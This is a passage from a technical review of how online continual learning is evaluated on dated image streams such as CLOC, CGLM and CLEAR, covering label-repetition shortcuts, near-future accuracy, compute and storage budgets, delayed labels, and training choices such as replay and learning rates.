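A more direct test of adaptation would be to score an older, frozen copy of the model on the same images. If the updated model scores 16% one day ahead and a copy saved six months earlier scores 15%, six months of updates have gained one point. Part of that gain may come from training on more images rather than newer ones, as with the accuracy matrix. To separate the two effects, the evaluator could train the old copy for the same number of additional updates, using only images from before it was saved.

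### The case for keeping the repeats

Runs of the same label reflect how people take photographs, and a deployed system may be right to use them. *PlaNet* (2016), the geolocation method that Cai and colleagues took as their starting point, included an experiment on Google+ albums. Averaging the predictions over an album increased the share of photographs located to the right street by 45.7%, relative to treating each photograph alone. A network that processed each album in sequence did even better, because it could handle trips with several stops.

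*Multi-modal Geolocation Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that reading one user's photographs in time order also helps, even if nobody has arranged them into an album. When the sequence mixed photographs from different users, the gain was hardly more than that from giving the network the time of each photograph.

Neither system received the true locations of neighbouring photographs, whereas online accuracy on CLOC assumes that the correct label arrives almost immediately after each prediction. That assumption can be realistic. For example, if someone uploads nine geotagged pictures from a phone and one from a camera without GPS, the nine geotags are good evidence of where the tenth picture was taken. But a model has no previous label to copy when the locations of all ten are unknown.

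Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, make a more theoretical case for scoring every next image. MDL stands for minimum description length, the idea that the best model of some data is the one that compresses them most. They add up the model's surprise at each correct label:

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | xₜ, all earlier examples)

This sum is the length of the code needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the images and the same learning method. A run of equal labels shortens the code, as any other regularity does. On this view, a model that uses the run has found real structure in the data, and there is no reason to remove that structure.

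They also argue that next-image scoring handles duplicates better than a held-out test set does. If a collection contains three near-identical copies of each photograph and a random 10% of the images are held out for testing, a model that only memorises will have trained on a copy of about 99% of the test images. In next-image scoring, the same model fails on the first copy of each photograph but is right on the other two, so its online accuracy is still about 67%. Next-image scoring therefore reduces the reward for memorising but does not remove it.

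On CLOC, their best model classified about 40% of next images correctly when every image was scored. Replay worked best there when it strongly favoured recent images, whereas on shuffled datasets they found nearly uniform replay best. Hammoud and colleagues found the opposite preference when predicting one day ahead, at least when the alternative was training on new images alone. Replay settings tuned on one of these scores may therefore do badly on the other.

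The 2024 transformer takes the idea furthest. For each new image, it can look back at several hundred recent images together with their correct labels, while training continues to update its parameters. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki state that Cai and colleagues had filtered out some short-term correlations, and they deliberately use the unfiltered stream. With every image scored, their results were as follows:

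| Model | Average online accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the last label | 12% |
| Transformer, recent labels but no images | 18% |
| Transformer, current image but no recent examples | 19% |
| Best earlier methods | 37–38% |
| Full transformer, frozen features from a standard network | 59% |
| Full transformer, with the image network trained on the stream | 67% |
| Full transformer, frozen features from a larger network | 70% |

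The best version reached 59%, close to double the earlier record. It is more informative to compare it with two versions of the same design that each lacked one source of information. Labels alone gave 18% and images alone 19%. Even the sum of these is well below 59%, so the transformer must be combining the two sources. For example, a photograph of a pebble beach might fit fifty regions, but if one with the same pebbles and light arrived two minutes earlier labelled Brighton, the earlier label is good evidence that this one is Brighton too.

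This is more than a blind shortcut, but it is different from learning how places change. Accuracy improved as the window of recent examples grew to about 512 images, or roughly an hour of CLOC. With a shift of 16,384 images, every example in that window would be more than a day old. Most of the 40-point gain over the version without recent examples would then probably disappear, but this is a guess because the paper does not report near-future accuracy.

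One experiment in the same paper bears on longer-term learning. Bornschein and colleagues stopped updating the transformer's parameters at various points in the stream but kept giving it recent labelled examples. Updates mattered most early on but still improved accuracy after 10 million images. Since the frozen and updated models received the same recent labels, repeated labels alone can't easily explain the difference. The gain could come from adaptation to drift or just from more training.

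For some streams, removing the dependence on earlier examples would remove the task. *MAcPNN* (2026), a method for learning from sequences of measurements, uses test streams built so that the correct label depends on several recent values, up to ten for weather data, so a model that ignored the past could not learn the rule. In CLOC, by contrast, a photograph's location does not depend on where the previous one was taken, although the previous label often helps a model guess it.

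### Choosing a score for a given use

Ghunaim and colleagues suggested building new datasets in which neighbouring images depend less on each other. Hammoud and colleagues prefer to keep the stream as it is and change the score, because deleting correlated images would make the order less natural.

Researchers who work on data streams have long used a simpler safeguard, which is to report the blind classifier's score beside the model's. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), repeating the last label scores 75% on a widely used version of the Electricity dataset. The paper also discusses Kappa-Temporal, a score that measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect accuracy a model covers:

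Kappa-Temporal = (model's accuracy − last-label accuracy) / (1 − last-label accuracy)

On CGLM, with a last-label accuracy of 50%, OverAdapt would get a Kappa-Temporal score of (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64, and random sampling of the past would get (0.34 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.32. The negative score is useful because it shows that a trained network did worse than a rule that ignores images, although Hammoud and colleagues scored their networks in batches of 64, which is harder than predicting one image at a time. But Kappa-Temporal can't change the ranking of methods on a stream, because it subtracts the same baseline from all of them, so OverAdapt would still come first.

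*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) follows this tradition on 24 streams. It includes a last-label baseline and scores models over windows of 50 examples with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for the agreement that class frequencies alone would produce. If one label fills most of a window, a model gets little credit for repeating it. CGLM's runs average two images, so a typical window would contain many landmarks and the correction would be small. Near-future accuracy works better for short runs. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists it among the metrics for online continual learning.

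The right score depends mainly on when labels arrive. Online accuracy over every image suits a system that receives correct labels within seconds and will often see several photographs from one person in a row. Cai and colleagues' first-album score is better if the next photograph usually comes from someone new. Near-future accuracy suits a system whose labels or updates arrive about a day late. S should then match the actual delay, even if the blind classifier already fails at a shorter one. A claim about adaptation over months needs test images from months ahead, such as CLOC's held-out images or CLEAR's next period. Repeated labels don't help on CLEAR, where a blind classifier would do no better than chance.

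Researchers running a new evaluation on CLOC can score the model at several shifts instead of one, such as zero, an hour, a day, a week and a month, and plot the blind classifier on the same axes. On a stored dataset, this requires only extra predictions because the later images are already on disk. A live system has to keep a copy of each model until the test images arrive, and Hammoud and colleagues recommend saving copies only periodically to limit storage.

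## Setting limits on compute, memory and labels

A claim that one model adapts faster than another means little unless both had the same resources. For instance, Lanzillota and colleagues' restarting network became much more accurate on CLEAR just from having four times as many updates per period. Hammoud and colleagues also found that the method with the best near-future accuracy differed between their fast and slow streams. A model can also gain an advantage by keeping every past photograph or by receiving each label moments after predicting it. Evaluators therefore have to limit computation, storage and how soon labels arrive.

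### Compute: a stream that does not wait

Most evaluations pause the stream while a model trains, so slow methods are not penalized. In the real-time protocol of Ghunaim and colleagues, new images keep arriving at a fixed rate. Let k be the time a method needs to train on one batch divided by the time between batches. If k is above 1, the method skips an average of k − 1 batches for every batch it trains on, and while it trains, it predicts with the last version of the model that finished training.

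Suppose method A has k = 1 and method B is twice as slow:

| Batch to predict | A has trained on | B has trained on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | 1 | nothing |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |

B trains on only half the data, and its newest training batch is two or three steps old when it predicts, compared with one step for A. In general, if a method trains on one of every k batches, its newest training batch is between k and 2k − 1 steps old when it predicts.

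Ghunaim and colleagues matched the stream's speed to plain replay, which therefore has k = 1. Each replay update uses 128 new images and 128 stored ones. For the other methods, they estimated k from the number of arithmetic operations. For example, LwF also runs an older copy of the network on each batch so that the new version can imitate its outputs. Running a network without training it takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so LwF has k = 4/3.

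| Method | What it adds to replay, or does instead | Relative cost | Online accuracy on CLOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | nothing | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | a different loss for new and stored images | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF | imitation of an older version of the model | 4/3 | 18.7% |
| RWalk | a penalty for changing important parameters | 2 | 16.1% |
| MIR | a search for the most useful images to replay | 5/2 | 11.9% |
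| PoLRS | three copies of the model, to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
| GSS | a search for a varied set of images to store | 6 | 9.1% |

The more compute a method needs, the lower its accuracy, almost without exception. PoLRS is the most striking case. It trails plain replay by 6.7 points here, even though Cai and colleagues designed it for CLOC and it had the best online accuracy in their comparison of learning-rate schedules.

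The methods that need more compute might have scored below replay only because they trained on fewer images. To check this, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed replay down to match each method, using the extra time for more updates on the same batch. Slowed replay still beat every method, but by no more than 3.5 points. GSS trails normal replay by 11.2 points, so at least 7 of those points come from skipped batches and outdated predictions, not from the method itself.

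A company could also buy more hardware so that a slow method keeps up with the stream. Ghunaim and colleagues tested this case with a slower stream, in which no method skips anything. RWalk now beat plain replay, but it no longer did when replay was allowed the same amount of computation. With matched computation, replay beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

Some of replay's advantage probably comes from runs of repeated labels. A method that skips batches misses the newest labels, which are the most useful ones to copy. Extra updates on the newest batch may also make the model rely more on copying. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* offers some evidence for this. On CLOC, making up to eight updates per batch raised accuracy when labels arrived immediately, but made almost no difference when they arrived 100 batches late. The extra computation evidently did more to help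 the model use very recent labels than to help it recognise places.

The protocol also assumes that photographs arrive much faster than they do in CLOC. At CLOC's average rate, 128 photographs take about 14 minutes to arrive, and a modern GPU could finish even GSS's update in seconds. The protocol suits a service that receives hundreds of times as many uploads, or one that can spare only a small fraction of a GPU. Ghunaim and colleagues had such services in mind, citing Twitter, where users posted 350,000 messages a minute.

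### Tighter budgets on CLEAR

*DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) applies the real-time protocol to CLEAR with compute budgets too small for even plain replay to train on every batch. It expresses the budget in forward passes, where one forward pass is the computation needed to predict labels for one batch. A replay update needs about six, because it covers twice as many images as arrive and training on an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it. With budgets of three, two and one forward passes per batch, replay can train on one in every two, three and six batches, respectively.

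| Method | Accuracy on CLEAR-10, budget of 3 passes | 2 passes | 1 pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 85.3% | 80.7% | 69.1% |
| ACE | 87.0% | 83.2% | 75.0% |
| aL-SAR (freezes layers to save work) | 84.7% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| DuoCL | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.6% |

DuoCL learns from every batch because it calculates the last layer directly instead of improving it step by step. If F holds the features of a batch of images and Y their labels, the method keeps two running totals:

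G ← G + FᵀF

C ← C + FᵀY

The weights of the last layer are then W = (G + λI)⁻¹C, where λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. The network has already computed F to make its predictions, so updating the totals takes almost no extra compute. Any remaining compute goes to training the rest of the network on a sample of recent images.

These results depend less on change over time than they seem to. CLEAR-10 has only 33,000 labelled images, or about 260 batches of 128, so replay on the smallest budget makes at most 43 updates in total. GSS makes about seven and scores 16%. Such low scores mostly reflect too little training. DuoCL lost less than 0.1 points when its budget was cut to a third, so training the rest of the network probably mattered little on CLEAR, where the pretrained features already separate the classes well. On CLOC, Arockiaraj and colleagues did compare DuoCL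 with a version that trains only the last layer, and DuoCL was more accurate month after month.

### A fixed number of updates per period

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* limits computation more simply, by giving the model a fixed number of updates in each period. The model can store everything and skips nothing. On CGLM, the limit is 100 updates of 1,500 images in each of 20 periods. By the end, the model can revisit only about a quarter of the stored photographs in a period.

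Methods that need more computation per update get fewer updates. Some choose their training images by running three times as many candidates through the network and keeping the best third. This doubles the computation per update, so they get 50 updates. Distillation methods, which imitate an older model as LwF does, get 67. This is slightly too few, because the paper's appendix counts the older model's forward pass as half a training step in this calculation but as a third of one elsewhere. Using a third would give them 75.

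No method beat a baseline that randomly draws equal numbers of stored images from each class. On CGLM, the baseline averaged 35.7% and the best distillation method 26.4%. Eight missing updates are unlikely to explain that difference. By the end of the stream, the gap was 11.4 points with 40 updates per period and 3.9 points with 400, so distillation falls further behind the baseline when computation is scarce.

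The test images come from the whole period and cover every landmark seen so far. The study therefore shows which methods learn most from a given number of updates, but it doesn't measure accuracy on later photographs separately. A fixed number of updates is easier to reproduce than a real-time stream because it doesn't depend on hardware. But it doesn't penalise a method for predicting with an old model while training, which matters if labels or images change within a period.

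### Memory: the case for storing everything

Most work on continual learning limits the number of stored images. Prabhu and colleagues argue that this limit is wrong for most commercial systems, because storage is cheap compared with training. They estimate that storing all of CLOC cost $920,000 in 1997 and $83 in 2017, while training a replay model on it once costs more than $2,000. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Forget Forgetting* using cloud prices, noting that a machine with eight A100 GPUs costs over $30 an hour, while a terabyte of storage costs under $25 a month.

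The comparison is less one-sided if the storage is rented. The $83 works out to 2 cents per gigabyte, but *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* gives that as Google's price for a single month. If the collection grew steadily to its full size over eight years, the rent would total about $4,000, twice the quoted cost of training. The argument is much stronger for CLEAR, for which the same paper estimates a few cents a month for storage and about $100 for a training run.

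ACM, Prabhu and colleagues' method of voting among similar earlier photographs, avoids most of this overhead by storing features instead of the photographs. A frozen, pretrained network and a small extra network convert each photograph into 256 numbers. ACM compares these with the stored numbers to make its prediction, and adds them to the store when the correct label arrives.

ACM learns a new example without a gradient step, so it can use a photograph's label for the next prediction, and it never overwrites an old label. At 4 bytes per number, all of CLOC would take up about 40 gigabytes. A search index reduces comparisons from tens of millions to a few hundred. The search adds roughly 5 milliseconds to the 10 the network takes on an ordinary processor, and search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored photographs.

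ACM's online accuracy was 35 points higher than the best competing method's on CGLM and 5 points higher on CLOC. Its retention was 20 points higher on both. All the methods could use every past photograph, and the others could make one update per batch. On CLOC, ordinary replay scored about the same with every past photograph as it had with 40,000 stored images, so it was held back by the limit on updates rather than the limit on storage.

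The 35-point lead overstates ACM's advantage. ACM received labels one photograph at a time, while the competing networks predicted 64 photographs before receiving any of their labels. This matters a great deal on CGLM because neighbouring photographs often share a label. In Hammoud and colleagues' near-future test, ACM's lead on CGLM was only 8 points. The difference in label timing doesn't affect the retention results.

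### Objections to unlimited storage

Privacy is the most common objection. Users may ask for their photographs to be deleted, and data-protection law or company policy may require deletion after a set time. Prabhu and colleagues reply that deleting a photograph does not protect its owner if the network has memorised it. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* adds that researchers have reconstructed training images using only the trained network, and that a small replay buffer breaks a deletion rule just as a large one does.

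These replies are good arguments against treating a small buffer as a privacy measure, but they don't justify keeping everything. A company that has to delete its photographs must still do so, regardless of what its network has memorized. ACM is well suited to deletion requests, because removing a stored entry removes that photograph's vote, whereas a network trained on the photograph would need further training or retraining from scratch. However, removing the entry doesn't undo the photograph's effect on ACM's small extra network if it was among the images used to train that network, which Prabhu and colleagues train on the earliest part of the stream.

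Limiting how long each image can be kept would test the legal constraint more realistically than limiting the number of images. With a 90-day limit, a model could keep about 1.2 million CLOC photographs at a time. Ghunaim and colleagues' buffer holds 40,000 images, or about three days of the stream. If it keeps the latest images, replay means revisiting only those few days.

Small devices are a better reason for a strict limit. Bidaki and colleagues cite limited storage and computation as the reason for methods that keep no past examples. But a device that is short of storage is usually short of computing power too, and saving one can use more of the other. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) replaces stored photographs with a few synthetic ones. It was tested on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, split into 100 groups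 of classes. The method needed 1.2 gigabytes of storage and 253 hours of computing time, compared with 12.9 gigabytes and 39 hours for iCaRL, an older replay method. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month and $3 per GPU-hour, that saves about 24 cents a month in storage but adds about $640 in computation. Another method in the same comparison, FeCAM, used no disk storage and took 50 hours, so the trade-off isn't always this bad.

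Others object to how researchers count memory. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) calls it unfair to compare methods that use very different amounts of memory, and calculates that storing 20,000 ImageNet photographs takes about 3 gigabytes. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some methods store images and others store features, and proposes a single memory budget for all of them. Counting everything in bytes makes sense even when storage is cheap, because readers can then judge whether a method would fit on a particular device.

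Cho and colleagues accept that storage is cheap but find a drawback to storing many old images. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding ten classes at a time. Storing more old images reduced forgetting, and plain replay then beat more elaborate methods with less computation. But the networks got worse at learning new classes, because new images made up a smaller share of the training data. Training time also grew with the number of stored images, so these experiments do not hold computation fixed.

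The same dilution would be extreme if a model sampled evenly from the whole history of a dated stream. At the end of CLOC, the latest day would supply about 0.03% of the training images. Whether this hurts depends on how much the latest day differs from the rest. Lanzillota and colleagues found no lasting harm from old images on CLEAR, where the classes stay the same.

### Labels that arrive late

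Online accuracy assumes immediate labels, which many tasks cannot supply. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* gives the example of doctors who need weeks of tests after surgery to tell whether a patient is recovering normally. In its experiments, the model predicts labels for batch t and then receives the correct labels for batch t − d. It can use the images from the d most recent batches, but not their labels.

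A simple replay model that ignores unlabelled images loses accuracy on every stream as the label delay d grows. On CLOC, a delay of one day lowers accuracy by 8.5 points. On CGLM, a delay of ten batches lowers it by 7.9 points, and extending the delay to 100 batches lowers it by only 1.5 more. Most of the drop on CGLM therefore comes from missing very recent labels, as expected on a stream with long runs of the same landmark.

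Yearbook shows real change more clearly. Delays of 10, 50 and 100 batches correspond to about 3, 17 and 34 years, and reduce accuracy by 5, 20.5 and 34 points. Part of the 34-point loss is unrelated to drift, because the model predicts the first third of the stream before receiving any labels. If the undelayed model scores about 95% and guessing scores about 50%, this accounts for about 15 of those points.

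Accuracy dropped in all the models around 1970, when long hair and afros became common among male students. Without a label delay, the model recovered quickly. With a 3-year delay, the drop was deeper but lasted about as long. With a 17-year delay, recovery took much longer because labelled portraits in the new style arrived so late. Few experiments on dated photographs show recovery from an identifiable change.

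### What unlabelled images can recover

The same paper tests ways to use the recent unlabelled images. Its method, importance weighted memory sampling (IWMS), predicts a label for each new image, picks stored images with the same label and similar features, and trains on those instead of the newest labelled batch. If the stream has just shifted to ski resorts, for example, the model trains on old pictures of ski resorts. IWMS takes no additional training steps.

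The paper also tests self-supervised learning, which trains on images without labels, for instance by training the network to match two crops of the same photograph. Test-time adaptation adjusts a copy of the model just before it predicts, typically to make its predictions more confident. The table gives the share of the accuracy loss that each approach recovers. Negative values mean the approach did worse than ignoring the unlabelled images.

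| Approach | CLOC, delay of 10 / 50 / 100 batches | CGLM, delay of 10 / 50 / 100 batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IWMS | 33% / 19% / 16% | 100% / 93% / 87% |
| Self-supervised learning | −27% / −2% / −7% | −29% / −27% / −23% |
| Test-time adaptation | −87% / −44% / −36% | −77% / −67% / −62% |

Self-supervised learning does badly partly because of the compute limit. Each update on unlabelled images replaces an update on labelled images, which would have helped the model more. IWMS probably does better on CGLM than on CLOC because a landmark photograph makes it clear which old images are relevant. On CLOC, the model predicts the wrong region more than four times out of five, so most of the images it rehearses come from the wrong place.

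Only part of the gain on CGLM comes from the unlabelled images. Replacing the newest labelled batch with random stored images, without using any unlabelled ones, also raised accuracy significantly. The delayed model had been overfitting to landmarks that people were no longer uploading. The recovery figures therefore overstate what the unlabelled images add, and the fairest measure of their contribution is the difference between IWMS and this random replacement.

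Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, study a longer delay, in which the model sees unlabelled images from an entire new domain before training on it. For instance, a new camera might start sending pictures before anyone has labelled them, while the old cameras stay in use. With replay and a ResNet, test-time adaptation raised median accuracy on the new domain from 43.2% to 55.7%, almost half the way to the 71.1% the model reached after training with labels.

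But accuracy on the old domains fell from 65.9% to 42.3%. Most of the drop came from batch normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal signals using averages measured on its data. Adaptation replaced the old averages with those of the new domain. Combeau and colleagues' remedy, DOSE, keeps separate averages for each domain and weights them by how likely an image is to belong to that domain. DOSE kept most of the gain, at 55.1%, and restored accuracy on the old domains to 65.7%.

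These domains are artificial, such as photographs with added fog or noise, or paintings in place of photographs, and each preview contains only one domain. CLOC is not divided into domains, and a batch mixes pictures from all over the world. This may explain why test-time adaptation helps on these domains and fails on CLOC. The method looks more promising for a sudden, visible change, such as a new camera, than for gradual drift in the pictures on a photo-sharing site.

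### What a report of results should state

Similar results on CLOC can come from different experimental settings. Ghunaim and colleagues report 20.3% for replay, and *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* reports 20.2% without a label delay. The first used a ResNet-50 and 40,000 stored images, while the second used a smaller ResNet-18 and about 524,000 stored images. The second paper describes its undelayed setting as identical to earlier work, but running either experiment with the other's settings might give a quite different result.

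| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Updates | number per batch or period, the work in each one, and any batches skipped |
| Batch size | new images per step, stored images added to them, and how many predictions the model makes before it receives a label |
| Delay | how late labels and finished updates arrive, in images and in hours or days |
| Storage | total bytes for images, features and extra copies of the model, and the rule for deleting old data |
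| Tuning | which settings were tuned, on which part of the stream, and with how many trial runs |

Tuning is the easiest of these to overlook, because the computation it uses usually isn't counted toward the limit. Ghunaim and colleagues set aside the first 5% of CLOC for tuning, as Cai and colleagues had. Ten trial runs on that part would take about half as much computation as training on the rest of the stream. PoLRS searches for a good learning rate while the stream is running, so the real-time protocol counts it as using three times as much computation as replay. The protocol doesn't count the computation used to choose replay's learning rate beforehand.

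The choice of settings can also determine which method comes out ahead. Ghunaim and colleagues found that RWalk's published penalty of 0.1 was too weak for CLOC and that 2 worked best. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* reused its ImageNet settings on CGLM without retuning, which avoids fitting them to the test stream but may favour methods that are less sensitive to them. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* tuned the methods that use unlabelled images on the first 10% of each stream, separately for each delay. Where the reported average includes the images used for tuning, a second average without them would show whether the ranking holds on the rest of the stream.

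## Training choices and pretrained models

Two models with the same limits on computation, memory and labels can still score very differently on a dated stream. They may use different training settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the choice of old images to replay. They may also start from different weights, and a network pretrained on millions of other photographs can label much of the stream correctly before adapting to it.

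### Learning rates

On CLOC, Cai and colleagues compared three schedules for the learning rate. One kept the rate constant. The cosine schedule lowered it gradually to zero over the H steps of the stream:

η(t) = η₀ · [1 + cos(πt/H)] / 2

PoLRS trained three copies of the network, one at the current learning rate, one at double that rate and one at half. After every 2 million images, it copied the parameters of the copy with the best online accuracy to the other two and used that copy's learning rate as the new current rate.

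PoLRS did best online, but the cosine schedule had the best transfer late in the stream. The timing suggests that its low learning rate was responsible. A third of the way through, when the cosine rate was still at 75% of its initial value, all three schedules did poorly on both past and future images. By two thirds of the way through, the rate had fallen to 25% and the cosine model was ahead.

A high learning rate makes the network follow the latest photographs closely, while a low rate averages over many batches. Following them closely helps if the next photographs are similar, and consecutive photographs in CLOC often share a label. A high rate also makes it easier to repeat recent labels. PoLRS selects the learning rate by online accuracy and would therefore favour this shortcut, which OverAdapt, from Hammoud and colleagues, exploited at the expense of retention. The conflict that Cai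 and colleagues found may therefore be partly between repeating labels and recognising places. Selecting the rates in PoLRS by near-future accuracy instead would test this.

Cai, Koltun and Sener (2022), in *Improving information retention in large scale online continual learning*, worked on the retention side of the conflict. They combined an optimiser based on moving averages with a matching learning-rate schedule and tested the pair on CLOC, Google Landmarks and ImageNet. The usual moving average keeps a second, slower copy θ̄ of the network's parameters θ:

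θ̄ ← βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ

With β close to 1, a single batch hardly changes the slow copy, even if the learning rate is high. The effect is similar to that of a low learning rate, but unlike the cosine schedule, this method doesn't require knowing when the stream will end. It is a sensible way to protect old knowledge, but a model that retains more has not necessarily adapted better. The 2021 experiments are a good reason to measure retention and adaptation separately.

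### The size of the replay buffer

Cai and colleagues also compared buffers holding the latest 40,000 images (about three days), 4 million (about ten months) and 39 million (the whole stream). No size gave the best online accuracy throughout. Two thirds of the way through the stream, the model with 4 million images did better than the one with 39 million on both past and future held-out images. By the end, the two retained about the same amount of what they had learned.

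Cai and colleagues traced the problem to the gap between accuracy on incoming images and accuracy on replayed ones. If the buffer was too small, the network overfitted to it and did much better on replayed images than on incoming ones. If it was too large, the network did much worse on replayed images, which they took as a sign that training put too little weight on adaptation. Their remedy, ADRep, checks the gap at regular intervals. It halves the buffer if accuracy is more than half a point higher on incoming images, and doubles it if accuracy is more than half a point lower.

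ADRep kept online accuracy close to the best throughout but did not do well on held-out images from other periods. Repeated labels may again be part of the reason. They raise accuracy on incoming images but not on randomly replayed ones, so ADRep could shrink the buffer even when the old images are still useful.

The paper's supplement has a cleaner test of whether the age of stored images matters. It compares two buffers of equal size, one holding the latest images and the other a random sample of all images so far. The random sample did slightly better when the buffers held 40,000 images, but the latest images did slightly better at 4 million, even on held-out images from the whole past.

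That last result is surprising because the buffer of recent images no longer held any from the early years. One possible explanation is that every photograph passes through such a buffer and has a similar chance of being replayed, whereas with a random sample the model replays the same images for years and skips most of the others. The differences were small, though, so the age of the stored images mattered little on CLOC once the buffer covered several months.

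### Batch size and biased gradients

In ordinary training, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate changes little. Cai and colleagues confirmed this on shuffled CLOC photographs, where batches of 64, 128 and 256 gave accuracies of 16.6%, 17.1% and 17.2%. When the photographs came in date order, larger batches hurt performance substantially, raising training loss and lowering online accuracy and accuracy on past and future images, with or without replay.

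Their explanation concerns the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the network's parameters. Let g be the gradient over all the data the model should handle, and ĝ the estimate from one batch. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖E[ĝ] − g‖² + E‖ĝ − E[ĝ]‖²

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. When the data is shuffled, the bias is zero and the variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch of 256 has a quarter of the variance of a batch of 64. In date order, however, a batch contains only photos taken within half an hour or so, and its gradient is biased towards the places photographed in that time. Cai and colleagues argue that a larger batch reduces the variance but increases the bias.

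The general point is convincing, since averaging more images from the same half hour can't make them representative of the year. It is less clear why bias should *increase* with batch size. A batch of 256 covers four times as much time as a batch of 64, so it should be slightly more representative. The paper doesn't measure either quantity.

The learning rate may also matter, because the larger batches came with larger steps. Suppose each update moves a parameter a fixed fraction of the way towards the best value for the current half hour. Four updates of 20% cover 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the distance, while one update of 80% covers 80%. The large step goes further towards a temporary target because the network can't recalculate its error along the way. This would explain poor accuracy on other periods better than it explains poor online accuracy. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate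 would help separate the two causes.

Cai and colleagues recommend the smallest practical batch size and used 64 for their final model. Other papers on CLOC use 64, 128 or 256, so a difference of a few points between papers may come from batch size alone.

### Favouring recent images

A small buffer can store a random sample of past images or favour newer ones. Reservoir sampling gives every past image an equal chance of being in the buffer. If the buffer holds k images, it admits the i-th image with probability k/i and deletes a random stored one. On CLEAR, Lin and colleagues tried a biased version that admits new images more often. Next-domain accuracy under the streaming protocol rose from 89.5% to 90.9%. The average covers nearly 30,000 test images, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

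The bias amounts to a gradual forgetting of old images. If new images enter with a fixed probability p, the chance that a stored image is still there after another a images is

(1 − p/k)ᵃ ≈ e^(−pa/k)

With k = 3,300 and p = 0.5, a stored image lasts for an average of 6,600 more, or two CLEAR buckets.

This gain seems to conflict with Lanzillota and colleagues' finding that old photographs do no lasting harm on CLEAR, but Lin and colleagues' other results resolve the conflict. Accuracy was 91.1% both with unlimited memory and when they kept only the newest bucket. Old images were therefore harmful only when the buffer was small and they took space from newer ones. If a buffer has room for one bucket's worth of images, a uniform sample of the first nine buckets includes only about 370 images from the newest one. Biased sampling recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

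On CLOC, outdated label frequencies are another reason to favour recent data. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, kept all the old images but gave them different weights in training. The weight depends on an image's age and its content x:

w(x, age) = Σₖ gₖ(x) · e^(−aₖ · age)

Each aₖ is a fixed rate of decay, and the 16 rates cover timescales from very short to very long. A small second network, g, sets the mix of rates for each image, so a picture of a passing event can lose its weight quickly while a picture of a cathedral keeps it. Jain and Shenoy trained this network to make the main model accurate on the months just after its training data.

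They trained on 54 months of CLOC, used the next 6 for validation and tested the frozen model on the following 60:

| Accuracy in test year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 45.9% | 45.4% | 44.1% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| RHO-Loss (selects images using the validation months) | 47.2% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 43.3% |
| Learned decay | 49.1% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

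The paper's caption labels these figures as error rates, but its text describes them as accuracies. Accuracy makes more sense, because a model should not make fewer errors as it ages. The figures are far above the 17% that Cai and colleagues reached with one pass over shuffled CLOC data. Longer training probably explains some of the gap, but comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other papers.

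RHO-Loss is the fairer baseline because it also uses the validation months, which are closer to the test period than any training image. Learned decay still beat it by 1.9 points in the first year and 3.9 in the fifth. A single fixed decay rate also beat equal weights, but by less than the learned mixture did.

The growing lead suggests that the second network not only favours recent photographs but also picks out images that stay useful for longer, since even the newest training image is years old by the fifth test year. Jain and Shenoy's analysis of the weights supports this, since images from the same period received very different weights. On FMoW-Time, the satellite images from *Wild-Time*, the method raised accuracy by 2.9 points on later years but also by 1.8 points on the training years, so part of its benefit there had little to do with drift. On later Yearbook portraits, Jain and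 Shenoy report 82.8% for their method and 83.7% for LISA, which mixes training images together, although they say that their method beat every baseline on *Wild-Time*.

### Pretraining on CLEAR's earliest photographs

Pretraining affected accuracy on CLEAR far more than any of these choices did. Lin and colleagues produced the features for their linear classifier with MoCo V2, which trains a network to recognise that two altered crops come from the same photograph. They used only the unlabelled images in bucket 0 for this pretraining. Under the streaming protocol, the best next-domain accuracy rose from 78.8% for networks trained from scratch to 91.4% for linear classifiers on the pretrained features, a reduction in errors of about 60%.

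Bucket 0 ends before the labelled photographs begin, so a network pretrained on it can't have learned from the benchmark's future. But most of the gain comes from a better starting point rather than from adaptation. The features were fixed as of April 2007 and still supported accuracy above 90% over the following seven years, while only the linear layer was updated on the stream.

### Lessons from the 2022 CLEAR challenge

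AIcrowd's *CLEAR Challenge* (2022), a public competition, barred pretrained networks and additional labelled data, and had the organisers retrain the top teams' models to check compliance. It did not restrict replay. According to *1st CLEAR Challenge (CVPR'22)*, the organisers instead limited training time to 12 hours per bucket on one graphics card, because memory is rarely the bottleneck in practice.

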